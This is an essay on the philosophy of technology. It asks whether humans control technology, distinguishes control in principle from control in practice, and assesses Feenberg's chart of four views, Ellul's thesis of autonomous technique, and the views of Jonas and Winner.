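# Human Control over Technology in Principle and in Practice

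## Technology, human ends and four views of how they relate

Whether people control technology is an old question in the philosophy and history of technology. The question is whether anyone decides, or could decide, which machines, methods and technical systems come into existence and how they develop afterwards. Philosophers, historians and social scientists disagree about most of it, including what "technology" refers to.

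People seem to make each invention deliberately, yet nobody seems to have chosen the combined result. An engineer who designs a pump has a purpose, a budget and usually an employer, and can give a reason for each decision. But no parliament or company ever compared a world built around the private car, with its suburbs and oil trade, with an alternative and chose the car. This may need no special explanation, since languages and cities also grow out of the deliberate acts of people who never planned the result. Or technology may follow a course of its own, which people carry out but do not set. If people can direct technology, it makes sense to ask what ends it should serve and to blame someone when it serves bad ones, but if they cannot, the sensible questions are mostly about how to adapt.

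### What the word covers

People use "technology" to mean at least three things. An artefact is a made object with a function, such as a hammer or a telephone. A technique is a way of doing something, such as crop rotation or double-entry bookkeeping. The French social theorist Jacques Ellul extended the term to all methods that people choose for their efficiency, including methods of organisation. A sociotechnical system is a set of artefacts together with the skills, rules, firms and institutions that make them work.

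The railway is the standard example of such a system. The cultural historian Leo Marx (2010) points out in *Technology* that the locomotive was a small part of it. Running a railway also took track, stations and signals, a company with a great deal of capital, a trained workforce large enough to work day and night, agreed track gauges, and a national system of time zones. It is even harder to say what belongs to automotive technology. Assembly lines, dealers and repair shops surely do, but perhaps road building, the rubber and glass industries, the mines that supply them and the oil business do too. Leo Marx compares estimating the "impact" of all this on society to estimating the impact of the bones on the human body.

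A claim that holds for one of these senses can easily fail for another. "Technology is a neutral tool" is most plausible for a hammer, which will drive nails for anybody. It is much less plausible for a railway, because a railway includes a company with a timetable and a chain of command, which already arrange people's lives in a particular way. "We could stop this if we wanted to" is true of a particular model of car, which its manufacturer can withdraw next year, but it is far from obviously true of motoring, because millions of people have homes and jobs that depend on it. "Technology changes society" is informative when it refers to an artefact, but nearly empty when the technology in question already includes firms, laws and workers.

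The history of the word explains some of the confusion. When "technology" entered English in the seventeenth century, it meant a branch of learning about the mechanic arts. The founders of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still had roughly that sense in mind in 1861. Arnold Toynbee gave his lectures on the Industrial Revolution in 1880–81 without using the word, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1911 had no entry for it, and Leo Marx argues that it did not enter popular speech until the 1930s. *Autonomous Technology*, by the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), traces how the word's meaning widened in Webster's dictionary. The 1909 edition defined technology as industrial science. By 1961 the definition covered all the means a people uses to provide itself with material goods, and Winner thought even this was too narrow for the way people used the word.

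Leo Marx argues that the vagueness of the word "technology" is itself a hazard, because it makes it easy to treat a complex set of human relations as a thing and then to credit that thing with causing events. Historians write, for example, that the mechanical cotton picker transformed southern agriculture and set off the migration of black farm workers to northern cities, and they leave out the economic and political relations that produced the upheaval. In Marx's view, technology as such "makes nothing happen". He adds that most technologies in a capitalist economy are owned by someone, so business owners, corporate managers and officials make the important decisions about their use.

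He is right about the grammar, and his point refutes much of the loose talk about where technology is "taking us". It is a weaker objection to the idea that technology is out of control. A bank run also consists entirely of people's decisions, yet none of the depositors controls it.

### Feenberg's chart

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg (2003), in *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, a lecture to undergraduates in Japan, sorted the main positions into four views using two questions. The first is whether technology is neutral, so that means and ends are separate, or carries values. The second is whether technology is autonomous or humans control it.

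| | Autonomous | Humanly controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: means and ends are separate | Determinism | Instrumentalism |
| Value-laden: means bring ends with them | Substantivism | Critical theory |

On every view in the chart, including those that call technology autonomous, people invent, build and sell it. Feenberg's question is whether they are free to decide how it will develop. Technology is autonomous if invention has its own laws, which people merely follow when they act in the technical domain, much as a clerk processes applications under rules the clerk did not write. It is controllable if people can determine the next step according to their intentions.

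Philosophers disagree about whether technology is value-neutral. A device can have a purpose even though studying its physical causes won't reveal one. Feenberg observes that, in the same way, studying a 1,000-yen note won't reveal what makes it money. Joseph Pitt defends neutrality because he thinks artefacts are dead matter and contain nothing that could bear a value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* reports that most other philosophers disagree, because an artefact by definition has functions, which suit it to some goals and make others difficult. That seems correct but establishes rather little, since a kitchen knife can be better for chopping than for stirring without committing its owner to a way of life.

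Instrumentalism is the view that technology is a neutral tool and its users decide what it does. The American slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people" expresses this view. The same gun can be used to rob a bank or to enforce the law, and whoever holds it decides which. Feenberg regards instrumentalism as the standard modern view, which most people hold without having thought about it. It fits a common textbook picture of engineering, in which a client brings a need from outside and engineers translate it into functional requirements, then into specifications and a blueprint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the starting point of this picture its biggest idealisation. Only a minority of design tasks begin with a customer who wants a particular artefact, and engineers set many of the others themselves, for instance when they notice something they could improve in an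 existing product. So a fair share of the ends arise within technical work, where the eventual users have no say in them.

Technological determinism holds that technology is neutral but not under human control. On this view, technology applies growing knowledge of nature to needs and faculties that all human beings share, as when the car extends the feet and the computer extends the brain. Since people choose neither the laws of nature nor their basic needs, they don't control technology either, and society has to adapt to it.

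In *Democratic Rationalization*, Feenberg divides determinism into two theses. The first is that technical progress follows one fixed sequence of stages. The second is that social institutions must adapt to the requirements of the technical base. A person could accept either thesis without the other. For example, inventions might arrive in a fixed order while societies used them in very different ways.

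Feenberg argues against the thesis about institutions by citing the debate in the British Parliament over the Factory Bill of 1844. Factory owners regarded child workers as a requirement of the machines, which they had built with children in mind. Their spokesman, Sir J. Graham, warned that shorter hours for women and children would conflict with the rate at which machinery depreciated, lower wages and be fatal in competition with foreign producers. Parliament eventually limited the working day and took children out of the factories, and the disaster he predicted did not happen. Work became more intensive, children went to school, and they later entered the labour market with skills and discipline that designers of machinery soon took for granted. The episode shows that a supposed technical requirement can actually be an owner's preference, though it does not show that all of them are. The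 remedy that worked was a law that bound every British mill at once, which no single owner could have done.

Japan offers a longer-running test of instrumentalism and determinism, the two views that treat technology as neutral. When the Meiji state set out to modernise the country in the later nineteenth century, its approach was at first firmly instrumentalist. Under the slogan *wakon yosai*, roughly "Japanese spirit, Western learning", it planned to import Western machinery and keep Japanese values. The machinery soon seemed to be undermining those values, as a determinist would expect. Feenberg does not decide which view was right, because the answer depends on how distinctive Japanese society still is, which remains disputed.

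Substantivism holds that technology embodies a definite way of life, which people adopt along with it. Feenberg's example is money, which shapes the lives of those who use it even though it looks like a neutral instrument that can buy nearly anything for nearly anyone. People who try to buy love with it end up with something else, and those who organise their whole lives around it live differently from, and worse than, those who give it a limited role. Substantivists think that a society that adopts technology is similarly changed, and becomes devoted to efficiency and power whatever it valued before. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger, the best-known substantivist, thought that modern technology turns everything into raw material, including human beings, and that people who control the world through technology do not control their own obsession with control.

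Most substantivists are also determinists, as Feenberg admits, so the two categories in the left-hand column of his chart overlap. They differ largely in whether they judge technology to be good or bad. Those he calls determinists, Karl Marx among them, were usually optimists who believed that technology served basic human needs, while substantivists deny that it serves anything so benign. Feenberg objects that substantivists look at mankind from too far away to see the difference between efficient weapons and efficient medicines.

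The last box, critical theory, is Feenberg's own view. He agrees with substantivists that technologies shape ways of life and with instrumentalists that people can control them, but he places that control in collective choices that come before individual use. For example, a country where anyone may own a gun is a different social world from one where almost nobody may, and people choose between those worlds through legislation. Feenberg wants to extend this kind of choice to the design of technology, under democratic control. He is encouraged by the example of the economy, which people a century ago thought followed inflexible laws and which democracies now expect to influence.

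The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Feenberg needs. Governments influence economies, but they still get recessions that none of them wanted. By his own definition, control means determining the next step in accordance with our intentions, and influence can fall far short of that. The gun law is a similarly limited example, because it governs who may own an artefact that already exists and leaves open whether anyone could have decided that it should exist. There is also no reason why one answer should fit everything called technology. Someone might be an instrumentalist about hammers and closer to a determinist about electricity grids.

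### How the debate developed

The question hardly arose in this form in ancient Greece, because a craft, or *techne*, included knowledge of what its products were properly for. Healing was the objective purpose of medicine, not just a use that somebody had found for it. In Feenberg's account, the founders of modern thought dropped this idea. Francis Bacon equated knowledge with power, René Descartes promised that the sciences would make people masters and possessors of nature, and purposes became something for people to choose. People gained enormous power, but no body of knowledge could any longer settle what that power was for.

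The Enlightenment writers Condorcet, Thomas Paine, Benjamin Franklin and Thomas Jefferson valued mechanical invention chiefly as a means to political ends, above all freeing people from kings, aristocrats and churches. Franklin declined a patent on his stove because he believed that people who benefit from others' inventions should be glad to serve others with their own. Leo Marx argues that this sense of invention as a means faded in the following century. By 1847, when Senator Daniel Webster dedicated a stretch of railway in New Hampshire, people saw the railway as progress itself rather than as a means that might or might not bring progress about. Henry Thoreau, then living at Walden Pond, complained of "improved means to an unimproved end". In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, the English writer Samuel Butler imagined a country that had banned all machines for fear that they would develop into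 a race and replace mankind.

Criticism dominated philosophical writing on technology for most of the century after Butler. Heidegger and Ellul both published their main statements in 1954, and Herbert Marcuse followed ten years later. Winner traces his own interest to December 1964, when a student speaker at Berkeley urged his audience to put their bodies upon the gears of the machine and make it stop. Winner thought the most striking feature of the intellectual mood that followed was puzzlement, as writer after writer announced technology as if it were a new discovery. These critics came overwhelmingly from the humanities and social sciences and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, had little first-hand knowledge of engineering. They tended to treat technology as a single thing, which made it easy to ask how it affects freedom but hard to see the choices made by people within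 it.

In the 1980s a new field, science and technology studies, began to examine how technologies are developed. Its social constructivists argued that social groups, rather than an inner technical logic, determine which designs succeed, and they often used the early bicycle as an example. Ethics of technology likewise came to see technological development as the result of human choices, "although not necessarily the intended result", in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's wording. Someone who worries that technology is out of control can accept this view, because the worry is about unintended results.

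Determinism became a term of reproach, but the arguments persisted. Sally Wyatt, a science and technology studies scholar, objects that determinism leaves no space for human choice and absolves people of responsibility for what they make and use. She also tells her colleagues that they cannot ignore determinism and hope it will disappear, in a passage reproduced in STS Infrastructures' *What three (or more) quotes capture the critical import of the text?* (2019). Swer (2023), in *‘Blessed are the breadmakers … ’*, finds that the optimistic form of determinism survives in cyber-utopianism, the belief that digital technology will improve society more or less by its own development. Artificial intelligence has lately revived the question of whether technology drives history. Technology and Society's essay *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (May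 2026) uses as its example a video lecture by US senator Bernie Sanders on AI and the working class, and notes that he never uses the term "technological determinism".

In *On Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe reviews what specialists have written about the doctrine. He searched Google Scholar for "technological determinism" and took the twenty highest-ranked references from each of three leading journals: *Science, Technology & Human Values*, *Social Studies of Science* and *Technology and Culture*. He judges that mostly critics use the term, and that they use it to dismiss certain kinds of claim.

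This result is evidence of the label's reputation, but it is very little evidence about whether technology is out of control. Two of the three journals belong to the field that grew up arguing against determinism, so a search for the phrase was likely to find people attacking it. Dafoe thinks the label has been unhelpful. He proposes treating determinism as a matter of degree, covering any claim that puts more weight on technology's autonomy and its power to shape society. He also argues that constructivists and determinists may both be right, at different scales of analysis.

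## What control in principle and control in practice mean

Dafoe suggests that technology can be more or less autonomous, which would mean that people can have more or less control over it. Someone who says "we are in charge" and someone who says "nobody is" may then both be right, because they often have different people and technologies in mind.

People have *control in principle* over a technological outcome if some combination of actions open to them would bring about the outcome they choose. They have *control in practice* if, organised as they now are, they would bring about that outcome if they chose it. For example, the states that own nuclear weapons could dismantle every warhead, so together they have control in principle over whether nuclear arsenals exist. But no authority can make all of them disarm, and each keeps its weapons partly because the others do. They could therefore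 lack control in practice even if all of them would prefer a world without nuclear weapons.

Both definitions describe what would happen if someone made a particular choice, so neither predicts what they will choose. A government with the legal power to close a power station, and officials who would obey, controls whether the station runs even if it will never close it. Control requires that a different choice would have led to a different outcome, so getting what one wants is not enough. A train passenger who likes the destination has no control over where the train goes, because it would have gone there whatever she wanted.

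### By whom, and over what

"Humans control technology" does not specify which humans or how much technology. A person can decide whether to own a smartphone, but not whether her bank and employer will assume she has one. The manufacturer controls only its own models. A state can forbid sales on its territory and redirect research by changing what it funds, but its laws may not apply to laboratories abroad. Humanity as a whole includes every inventor, buyer and official, so it is hard to think of anything in the course of technology, apart from the laws of nature, that they could not change by acting together.

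Firms and governments can make decisions, but none of them has enough reach to set the whole course of technology. Only humanity as a whole does, and it has no way of making a decision. People who disagree about whether technology is under control are therefore often talking about different things. Those who think it is tend to point to a firm or a government and a particular artefact, while those who think it isn't tend to point to humanity and the whole course of technology.

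### Feasibility as yes or no, and as a matter of degree

Political philosophers have worked on the meaning of "can" for their own purposes, mainly to judge when it is fair to dismiss a proposal as unrealistic. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, treat feasibility as a relation between agents, the actions and outcomes they pursue, and their historical circumstances. They propose two tests, one with a yes-or-no answer and one that compares options. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, expresses both as probabilities. An outcome O passes the yes-or-no test if some agent has an available action A that gives it any chance at all:

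BF(O) if and only if there is an action A such that P(O | A) > 0

The graded test takes the action that gives the outcome its best chance and asks how good that chance is:

SF(O) = P(O | best available A)

Suppose all the grapes in a vineyard have to be picked before they rot. The probability of success is very high if a fruit-pickers' union is free nearby, and close to zero if there is only one person. But a cautious assessor might not put the second probability at exactly zero, and then both cases pass the yes-or-no test. Lawford-Smith therefore thinks the graded test is more useful. A yes-or-no test has to be lenient to avoid ruling out good outcomes too early, but a lenient test rules out very little.

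Hard constraints, in her terms, make an outcome impossible, while soft constraints only make it less likely. Hard constraints include the laws of logic and nature, as well as the absolute limits of a budget or workforce, though those limits may change later. Soft constraints include the economic system, institutions, culture and the willingness of other people. The agent's own willingness doesn't count, because the test assumes that the agent tries. How feasible an outcome is therefore depends on who is trying to bring it about. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave the country, but not very feasible for Australia to take them in, because Kim would first have to let them out.

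It also matters whether something is feasible *for* a person or merely feasible. In one of Lawford-Smith's examples, it is feasible that Jonathan will run ten kilometres because Stephanie can threaten to spike his vegan meals with dairy products. Some reassurances about technology also depend on what someone else can do. A regulator could ban a harmful product and so remove it from the shops, but the regulator's power gives the people who use the product no control.

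Roughly, a specific agent has control in practice if it scores high on the graded test for each outcome it might choose. How high the score must be is a matter of judgement. Control in principle requires less than Lawford-Smith would accept as feasibility. She grants that ending global poverty and reaching carbon neutrality are possible, since every country could take steps that would together achieve them. But she refuses to call them feasible, because that would ignore how hard it is for countries to act together. She is right if the aim is to choose a policy. The looser notion is still useful because it is usually what people mean when they say that humans made technology and so could change it.

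### Why "each of us could stop" does not imply "we can stop"

Sometimes the individual actions are incompatible. Any one depositor can empty her bank account today, but the bank doesn't hold enough cash for all of them to do it. More often people could perform the actions together, but getting them to do so is difficult.

In *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, Lawford-Smith (2012) derives a group's abilities from those of its members. In one example, four furniture removers drop a piano, trapping a child, and it takes all four to lift it. The company can lift the piano because each man can lift his share. But if one of them has good reason to believe that another will run away, lifting his own corner is futile, and he would do better to look for help. If all four have good reason to believe this, nobody lifts the piano, although each has acted sensibly. Lawford-Smith accepts the odd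 consequence that the company can be to blame when none of its members is.

She distinguishes this case from three others, which also apply to technology. In the first, every contribution makes things a little better, as with reducing many kinds of pollution, so one person can start alone. In the second, a certain number of contributors is enough, so the rest can stay out, and sometimes they must because extra helpers would get in the way. In the third, everyone is needed, so one refusal defeats the effort. Giving up a line of research completely is often like this, since a single laboratory can keep it going.

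The political philosopher David Estlund, in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), assumes that a society can meet a standard only if its members can behave in the ways this requires. On this assumption, individual ability is necessary, but an example in *Precis of Utopophobia* (Estlund, 2020) shows why it is not sufficient. A patient will die without surgery, and will die in agony if one doctor cuts and nobody stitches. The two doctors, Slice and Patch, will each go golfing whatever the other does. Slice is right not to cut, given that no one will stitch, and Patch has no incision to close. The patient's survival was in principle within the two doctors' joint control, but neither could have secured it alone.

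Philosophers disagree about whether an unorganised group "can" do anything. Lawford-Smith holds that a group is an agent only if it has some procedure for making decisions. Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, agrees that other groups are not agents but thinks they still have abilities. One of her examples is a path through a forest that thousands of people wore over time without coordinating, and that no walker could have cleared alone. On her view, a single ability of the group explains such an outcome better than a long list of individual abilities, particularly where different individuals could have produced the same result. By this reasoning, humanity can make the planet uninhabitable and can probably alleviate global warming. But Collins denies that humanity has an obligation to alleviate it, because humanity cannot make decisions.

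The forest path is a fair model of much technological change. It also shows how little control such an ability can give people. The walkers made the path, but they never had a way to decide where it should run.

### Why "we will not" does not imply "we cannot"

People also make the opposite mistake of inferring that nobody could give up a technology from the fact that nobody ever will. Estlund points out that he will not dance like a chicken during a lecture, although he easily could. He proposes that a person can do something if and only if she would tend to succeed if she tried and did not give up. The word "tend" excludes luck. Someone might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, but that doesn't mean she is able to.

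A third possibility between "will not" and "cannot" is that people cannot bring themselves to act. Estlund imagines a man called Bill who dumps his rubbish by the roadside because he is too selfish to do anything else with it. No phobia or illness prevents him from stopping, only his own will. In Estlund's view, Bill is able to stop and is still required to, and his excuse would be no better if every human being shared it. If that is right, even proof that human nature drives people to build whatever they know how to build would not show that they are unable to refrain.

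David Wiens challenged Estlund's claim that people can be able to do what they cannot bring themselves to do, and Estlund (2015) defended it in *Reply to Wiens*. Nicholas Southwood argues that Estlund's objection to appeals to human nature fails, although he thinks its failure points to a different way of resisting them. The dispute matters less for questions about technology than it might seem. Estlund can set predictable selfishness aside because he is asking what justice can demand, but someone drafting a ban has to take it into account. Estlund himself says that a society should not set up institutions that people will not be able to bring themselves to comply with. He adds that what people can bring themselves to do often depends on the threats and incentives around them, which laws can change.

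When a group keeps using a technology, it matters whether most of its members want to keep it. If nearly everybody prefers to keep the car, its survival is no evidence that motoring is out of control, because people have what they chose. But if most people would rather be rid of it and each keeps driving because the others do, control in practice has failed, because each driver's unwillingness to stop helps prevent everyone else from stopping.

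### Four hard cases

Each driver in a traffic jam controls their own car, and none of them wants the jam. Suppose the road would have been clear if a fifth of them had left an hour later. Then the drivers have control over the jam in principle. They don't have control in practice, because somebody has to settle who waits. Goodwill alone isn't enough, since if they all wait an hour, the jam forms an hour later. A city can roughly settle who waits by charging drivers to use the road at rush hour, so it can have control in practice over a jam even when the drivers don't.

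It would be perverse to say that a robbery victim with a gun pointed at her is in control, even though she can refuse to hand over her wallet by Estlund's definition. If she tried to hold on to it until the robber fired, she would probably succeed. Lawford-Smith's graded test gives much the same result, because it measures how likely an action is to work and not how hard it is for the agent. Both definitions can account for the victim's lack of control if the outcome includes what happens to her as a result of her choice. She has some control over whether she gives up the wallet, but nothing she can do will reliably let her keep both the wallet and her life, which is the outcome she would choose.

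Lawford-Smith gives more weight to personal sacrifice when she asks whether the German army could have overthrown Hitler. The soldiers had weapons and training, but informants were everywhere and the penalty for treason was in all likelihood death. She concludes that they did not really have the option. She treats two obstacles as one. The informants made a plot likely to fail, which is a lack of control on any definition. The death penalty made a plot extremely dangerous for the soldiers, which affects control only if the outcome they chose included surviving. A company that must buy a new machine or go bankrupt is like the robbery victim, except that there may be no robber, because competing firms can all threaten one another.

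Suppose the driver of a moving car faints, and the passenger could take the wheel but has never learned to drive. She has control in principle, in the thin sense that some series of movements she is strong enough to make would stop the car safely. But she lacks control in practice, because she doesn't know which movements to make and so would not tend to succeed if she tried. Ignorance of a technology's effects can leave a whole society in the same position. Control also depends on the time in question. Lawford-Smith notes that she cannot speak Portuguese now but has the ability to speak it later, because she can enrol in a class. Similarly, driving lessons would give the passenger control next year but not in the next ten seconds, so a claim of control should specify a time.

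The last case is a group that could build the institution it lacks. Drivers in a place with no traffic authority could found one, and countries that want to restrain a dangerous technology could set up a body to do so. Lawford-Smith counts forming an organisation as something individuals can sometimes do, but it depends on at least one other person being willing. The same problem can then arise again, because a person who wants the group to act must first get the others to organise, and they may refuse unless they expect everyone else to join. The problem ends only when people come to believe that the others will do their share.

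Whether a group has control in practice therefore depends on the institutions it already has. The British Parliament could limit the working day in every mill because it already existed when people first wanted such a limit. A country whose legislature can create a new regulator by an ordinary vote also has control in practice, after some delay. But if founding an institution requires the same cooperation it is meant to provide, the group has control only in principle.

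### Jonas's three degrees of power

The philosopher Hans Jonas described the missing capacity as third-degree power in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979). Rosół (2020) quotes the central passage in *The Notion of Power in Hans Jonas' Das Prinzip Verantwortung*. First-degree power is power over a nature that once seemed inexhaustible. It turns into second-degree power, which has "wrested control of the first from the user's hands", so that people feel compelled to keep exercising a power they supposedly own. Third-degree power is power over second-degree power, and it would let people limit themselves before nature limits them.

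Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, had already suggested how people might lose control of a power they use. Managing and extending the artificial environment takes constant inventive work, and each success creates more to manage. The effects also accumulate, so later people act in situations that the first inventors never faced. Jonas thought that the aggregate matters, "not the individual doer or deed", and that people's power to act had come to exceed their power to foresee and judge.

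Rosół's account of the three degrees does not fit the passage he quotes. He takes the first to be any organism's ability to affect its surroundings, even a bacterium's. He takes the second to be the use of instruments, which he also finds in orangutans and dolphins, and the third to be a reflective attitude towards such instruments. But Jonas's text defines the second degree by loss of control, and an orangutan using a stick has not lost control of anything. Ploughs and fishing nets, which Jonas described in 1972 as too weak to upset the balance of nature, belong to the first degree. Rosół comes closer when he compares Jonas with Hegel. He matches the body and the tool to the first degree and the machine, with which power begins to gain independence from its maker, to the second.

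His reading of the third degree misses more. Jonas calls for a power that can enforce limits, but a driver can reflect on a traffic jam without shortening it. People under a second-degree power carry out every step themselves and could together act differently, but they have no means of doing so. Their control is therefore only in principle. Third-degree power is the ability to turn it into control in practice, which requires knowing what to do, a way to decide to do it, and a way to enforce the decision. Jonas had restraint in mind, but people could also use this ability to advance a technology.

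Jonas expected the new responsibility to take the form of public policy, and he doubted that representative government in its existing form could meet it. Elected governments answer to present interests, and people not yet born cannot press their own. A legislature that steered technology exactly as living voters wished would have control in practice, but it could still fail future generations, the people Jonas was most worried about.

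## The claim that technology has become autonomous

The biologist René Dubos accepted that, in theory, technology could not escape human control, but thought that "in practice it is proceeding on an essentially independent course". Winner quotes him in *Autonomous Technology*, along with the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who compared the spread of technical civilisation to a biological process, and the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who feared that people were becoming the servants of a machine they had built to serve them. Winner concedes that the idea of technology out of control looks bizarre, but asks why so many sensible people have come to believe it.

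The fullest argument that technology has become autonomous is in Ellul's *The Technological Society* (1964), first published in French in 1954. Ellul was a historian of law and a sociologist at Bordeaux.

### What Ellul meant by "autonomous"

Ellul defined technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of activity, at a given stage of development. Assembly lines, filing systems and advertising campaigns are all techniques in this sense. He thought that methods of organisation had changed society more than machines had, and that most of these methods came before the machines.

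People have always had techniques, so Ellul needed to explain what had changed. In older societies, he argued, methods developed slowly, and custom, religion and taste governed them alongside efficiency. *Technique and Control*, a recent study of his sociology, repeats his example of early sewing machines, which their makers decorated with cast-iron flowers. Ellul traced the break to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and gave four causes. Technical experience had long been accumulating, the population was growing, and the economy was stable enough to support innovation but flexible enough to absorb it. The most important cause was that churches, guilds, villages and families, which had once been able to reject new methods, were losing their authority. On this account, technique acquired its autonomy historically, and autonomy is not a property of tools as such.

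The word "autonomy" comes from moral and political thought, where it means living under laws one has made for oneself. Ellul meant that technique develops by its own criteria, and that politics, economics and morality can help or hinder it but not set its direction. He concluded that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy."

Some readers took Jacques Ellul to mean that nothing could affect technique at all. He answered them in *The Technological System*, published in English in 1980. He compared technique to a sovereign state, which cannot do whatever it pleases but is still in a different position from a colony. He accepted that governments can halt a line of technical progress and that a shortage of money can delay one. He also denied that technology and morality were two divinities fighting each other, arguing that human beings give technique its supremacy by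 believing in it. Changing its direction would take "a tremendous effort", but he did not call the situation absolutely beyond remedy.

This is much milder than the last chapter of *The Technological Society*, where Ellul calls it "vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided". In the milder version, which is easier to defend, he in effect denies only that people control technique in practice. But he added that a government that defies a technical imperative will lose in the end and ruin itself. Much of the theory depends on this addition, because without it Ellul would be saying only that technique is hard to steer.

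### The argument and its weak points

Ellul's book is long and its argument is scattered, but it comes down to four premises:

1. People choosing between methods adopt the most efficient one almost automatically.
2. Each new technique creates openings and problems that call for further techniques.
3. Techniques depend on one another and so form a single system, which people cannot accept or refuse in parts.
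4. Values from outside the system, such as religious or moral ones, lose the power to stop or redirect it.

If all four are true, technique develops by its own criteria and people merely carry the development out.

Ellul called the process in the first premise automatism. Once measurement has identified the "one best way", he thought, the person who supposedly chooses is only a device for recording the result. He knew that firms do not always adopt the best method. A company may keep an old machine until it has paid the machine off, or use a patent to block a better one, so he thought capitalism often slowed technique.

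But efficiency is a ratio between what a method yields and what it uses up, and somebody has to decide what counts on each side. Suppose that one set of looms weaves a day's cloth with ten workers and one ton of coal, while another weaves the same cloth with five workers and three tons. If a worker costs £1 a day and coal costs £2 a ton, the first set costs £12 a day to run and the second £11, so the mill owner buys the second. Now suppose that Parliament charges the mill £1 for the smoke from every ton. The costs become £13 and £14, so the first set is now more efficient, although the looms haven't changed, because smoke has been added to the list of costs.

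Ellul's premise needs no such list when one method is better than another in every respect, for instance by using less labour and less coal. The premise is also plausible once an organisation has fixed its measure of cost, because its managers then have little left to decide. But people choose the measure, and Ellul doesn't show that they must all choose the same one. Competition might force them to, but his argument lacks this mechanism.

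Ellul called the way techniques multiply self-augmentation. Thousands of anonymous technicians each add a small improvement, and what they make for one purpose turns out to serve another. In *The Technological System* he cites early textile machines and steam engines, which needed precisely made metal parts to run smoothly, so their makers had to improve machine tools too. Techniques also multiply because people use more engineering to address the problems they cause, as they did when the car brought accidents, congestion and sprawling suburbs. Ellul stated two laws, that technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible and that it tends to grow geometrically because each technique can combine with those already in use. The second law has some support, since ten techniques can form 45 different pairs and twenty can form 190. But the number of possible combinations does not show how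 many are worth making, or that anybody has to make them.

"Call for", in the second premise, is a figure of speech, because only people can call for something. People downstream of a polluted river may call for a treatment plant, but they may equally call for the factory to stop, and Ellul has to explain why those who want it stopped so seldom get their way. Critics complained early on that he was treating technique as an agent. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* recounts a conference at which the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong agreed with much of an essay by Ellul but objected that "he makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". Hans Oberdiek (1990), in *Technology: Autonomous or Neutral*, also finds that Ellul anthropomorphises technology. Winner quotes Seymour Melman, a critic of the American military economy, as saying that "Men may be captives, but only of other men."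 Melman thought that talking about technology as an agent was politically useless because it hides the people who make the decisions.

The claim that technology is autonomous can also serve as an excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, told the Nuremberg tribunal that nothing could stop "unleashed technology", and in his memoirs he attributed the extent of the regime's crimes partly to its technical means. Winner finds this plea understandable but thinks it cannot be justified. Oberdiek points out that instrumentalism relieves engineers of responsibility just as thoroughly, by passing it to end users.

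Most of what Ellul wrote can be restated as claims about people. "Technology does not tolerate moral judgement" becomes "technicians take no notice of moralists", which is a claim about technicians' motives and incentives and needs evidence about them. Some of the evidence goes against him. *Technique and Control* argues that he underplays the part of businesses and governments, and uses Elizabeth Eisenstein's history of printing as an example. By 1500 every major European city had at least one print shop. These shops were capitalist enterprises with debts and overheads, so their owners had to keep finding new markets, and they printed for churches, states, scholars and rebels. Much later, the Allies' need for accurate artillery calculations drove the early development of the computer, and the US Department of Defense paid for the network that grew into the internet. In each case identifiable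 people wanted something and paid for it, which Ellul's idea of an "internal logic" obscures. But the same cases give little support to the view that people controlled the outcome. The Department of Defense wanted universities and contractors to share information stored on different computers, and nobody there chose what the internet later became.

The third premise is that techniques form one system, so that their good and bad uses come together. Ellul's example was policing. He argued that a force that taps telephones and keeps files on suspects will extend these methods until it watches the whole population, because that is the most efficient way to catch criminals. The growth of electronic surveillance since he wrote makes this look like one of his better predictions. But many countries require the police to get a warrant before they tap a telephone, which makes catching criminals slower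 and has not made policing collapse. A society can therefore adopt the technique and still restrict its use, at least to that extent.

At the conference where Ong spoke, Gerard Piel, the editor of *Scientific American*, suggested that Ellul's idea of technique was too broad. This breadth especially weakens the third premise. If technique includes administration, economic planning and much of the law, little is left outside it to control it, and its autonomy follows partly from the definition.

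Ellul supported the fourth premise, that outside values lose their hold, largely by citing what scientists and technicians believed. In 1961 the French education ministry surveyed students at the elite scientific schools and found that almost all of them saw no value in philosophy. They thought French lessons were useful for writing reports and literature was a waste of time. In 1967 the biologist Jacques Monod argued in his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France that modern people were unhappy because they clung to values that science had made obsolete, and that they should adopt an "ethics of knowledge" instead. Ellul took the lecture as an unusually frank statement of the new morality, in which good and bad depend on whether something supports or hampers technical progress.

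Such evidence shows that many technical people disliked moral interference, and perhaps that they thought it silly, but not that they were free of it. One of Ellul's own examples suggests they weren't. French courts refused to allow certain experiments on human beings even when the subject consented, and the researchers could only complain that the law was impeding progress. Ellul also cites the World Medical Association's Helsinki declaration of 1964 as permission for such experiments, although it was largely a list of conditions on them.

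Oberdiek's most general complaint is that a theory which seems to explain so much explains nothing. Ellul's treatment of politics supports this complaint. He would count a government's adoption of the most efficient method as confirming automatism, and its refusal as an obstruction that technique will eventually overcome. Since he gives no date, no refusal can count against his theory. He argued the same way with the Marxist writer Benjamin Coriat, who held that capital determines which technologies come into use. Ellul replied that technology had the same structure and effects in the Soviet Union as in the West. When Coriat pointed to China as an exception, Ellul answered that China might not yet have reached the technological stage.

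Ellul's definite predictions have fared badly. He agreed with Marx that technical progress must eventually crush capitalism, and in *The Technological System* he wrote that classical capitalism had been "losing every contest" for half a century while technologies developed towards socialism. But the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and capitalism shows no sign of collapsing.

### Winner on drift and sleepwalking

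Winner took up Ellul's subject and many of his observations, but approached it as a breakdown in ordinary beliefs about technology. He singled out the beliefs that people best understand the things they have made, that they firmly control them, and that technology is a neutral tool. These beliefs fit a hammer much better than an electricity grid. Each specialist understands part of the grid through concepts that are obscure to outsiders and even to specialists in other fields, operators have to keep to the system's schedule, and households have arranged their lives around the supply before anyone asks what they want to use it for.

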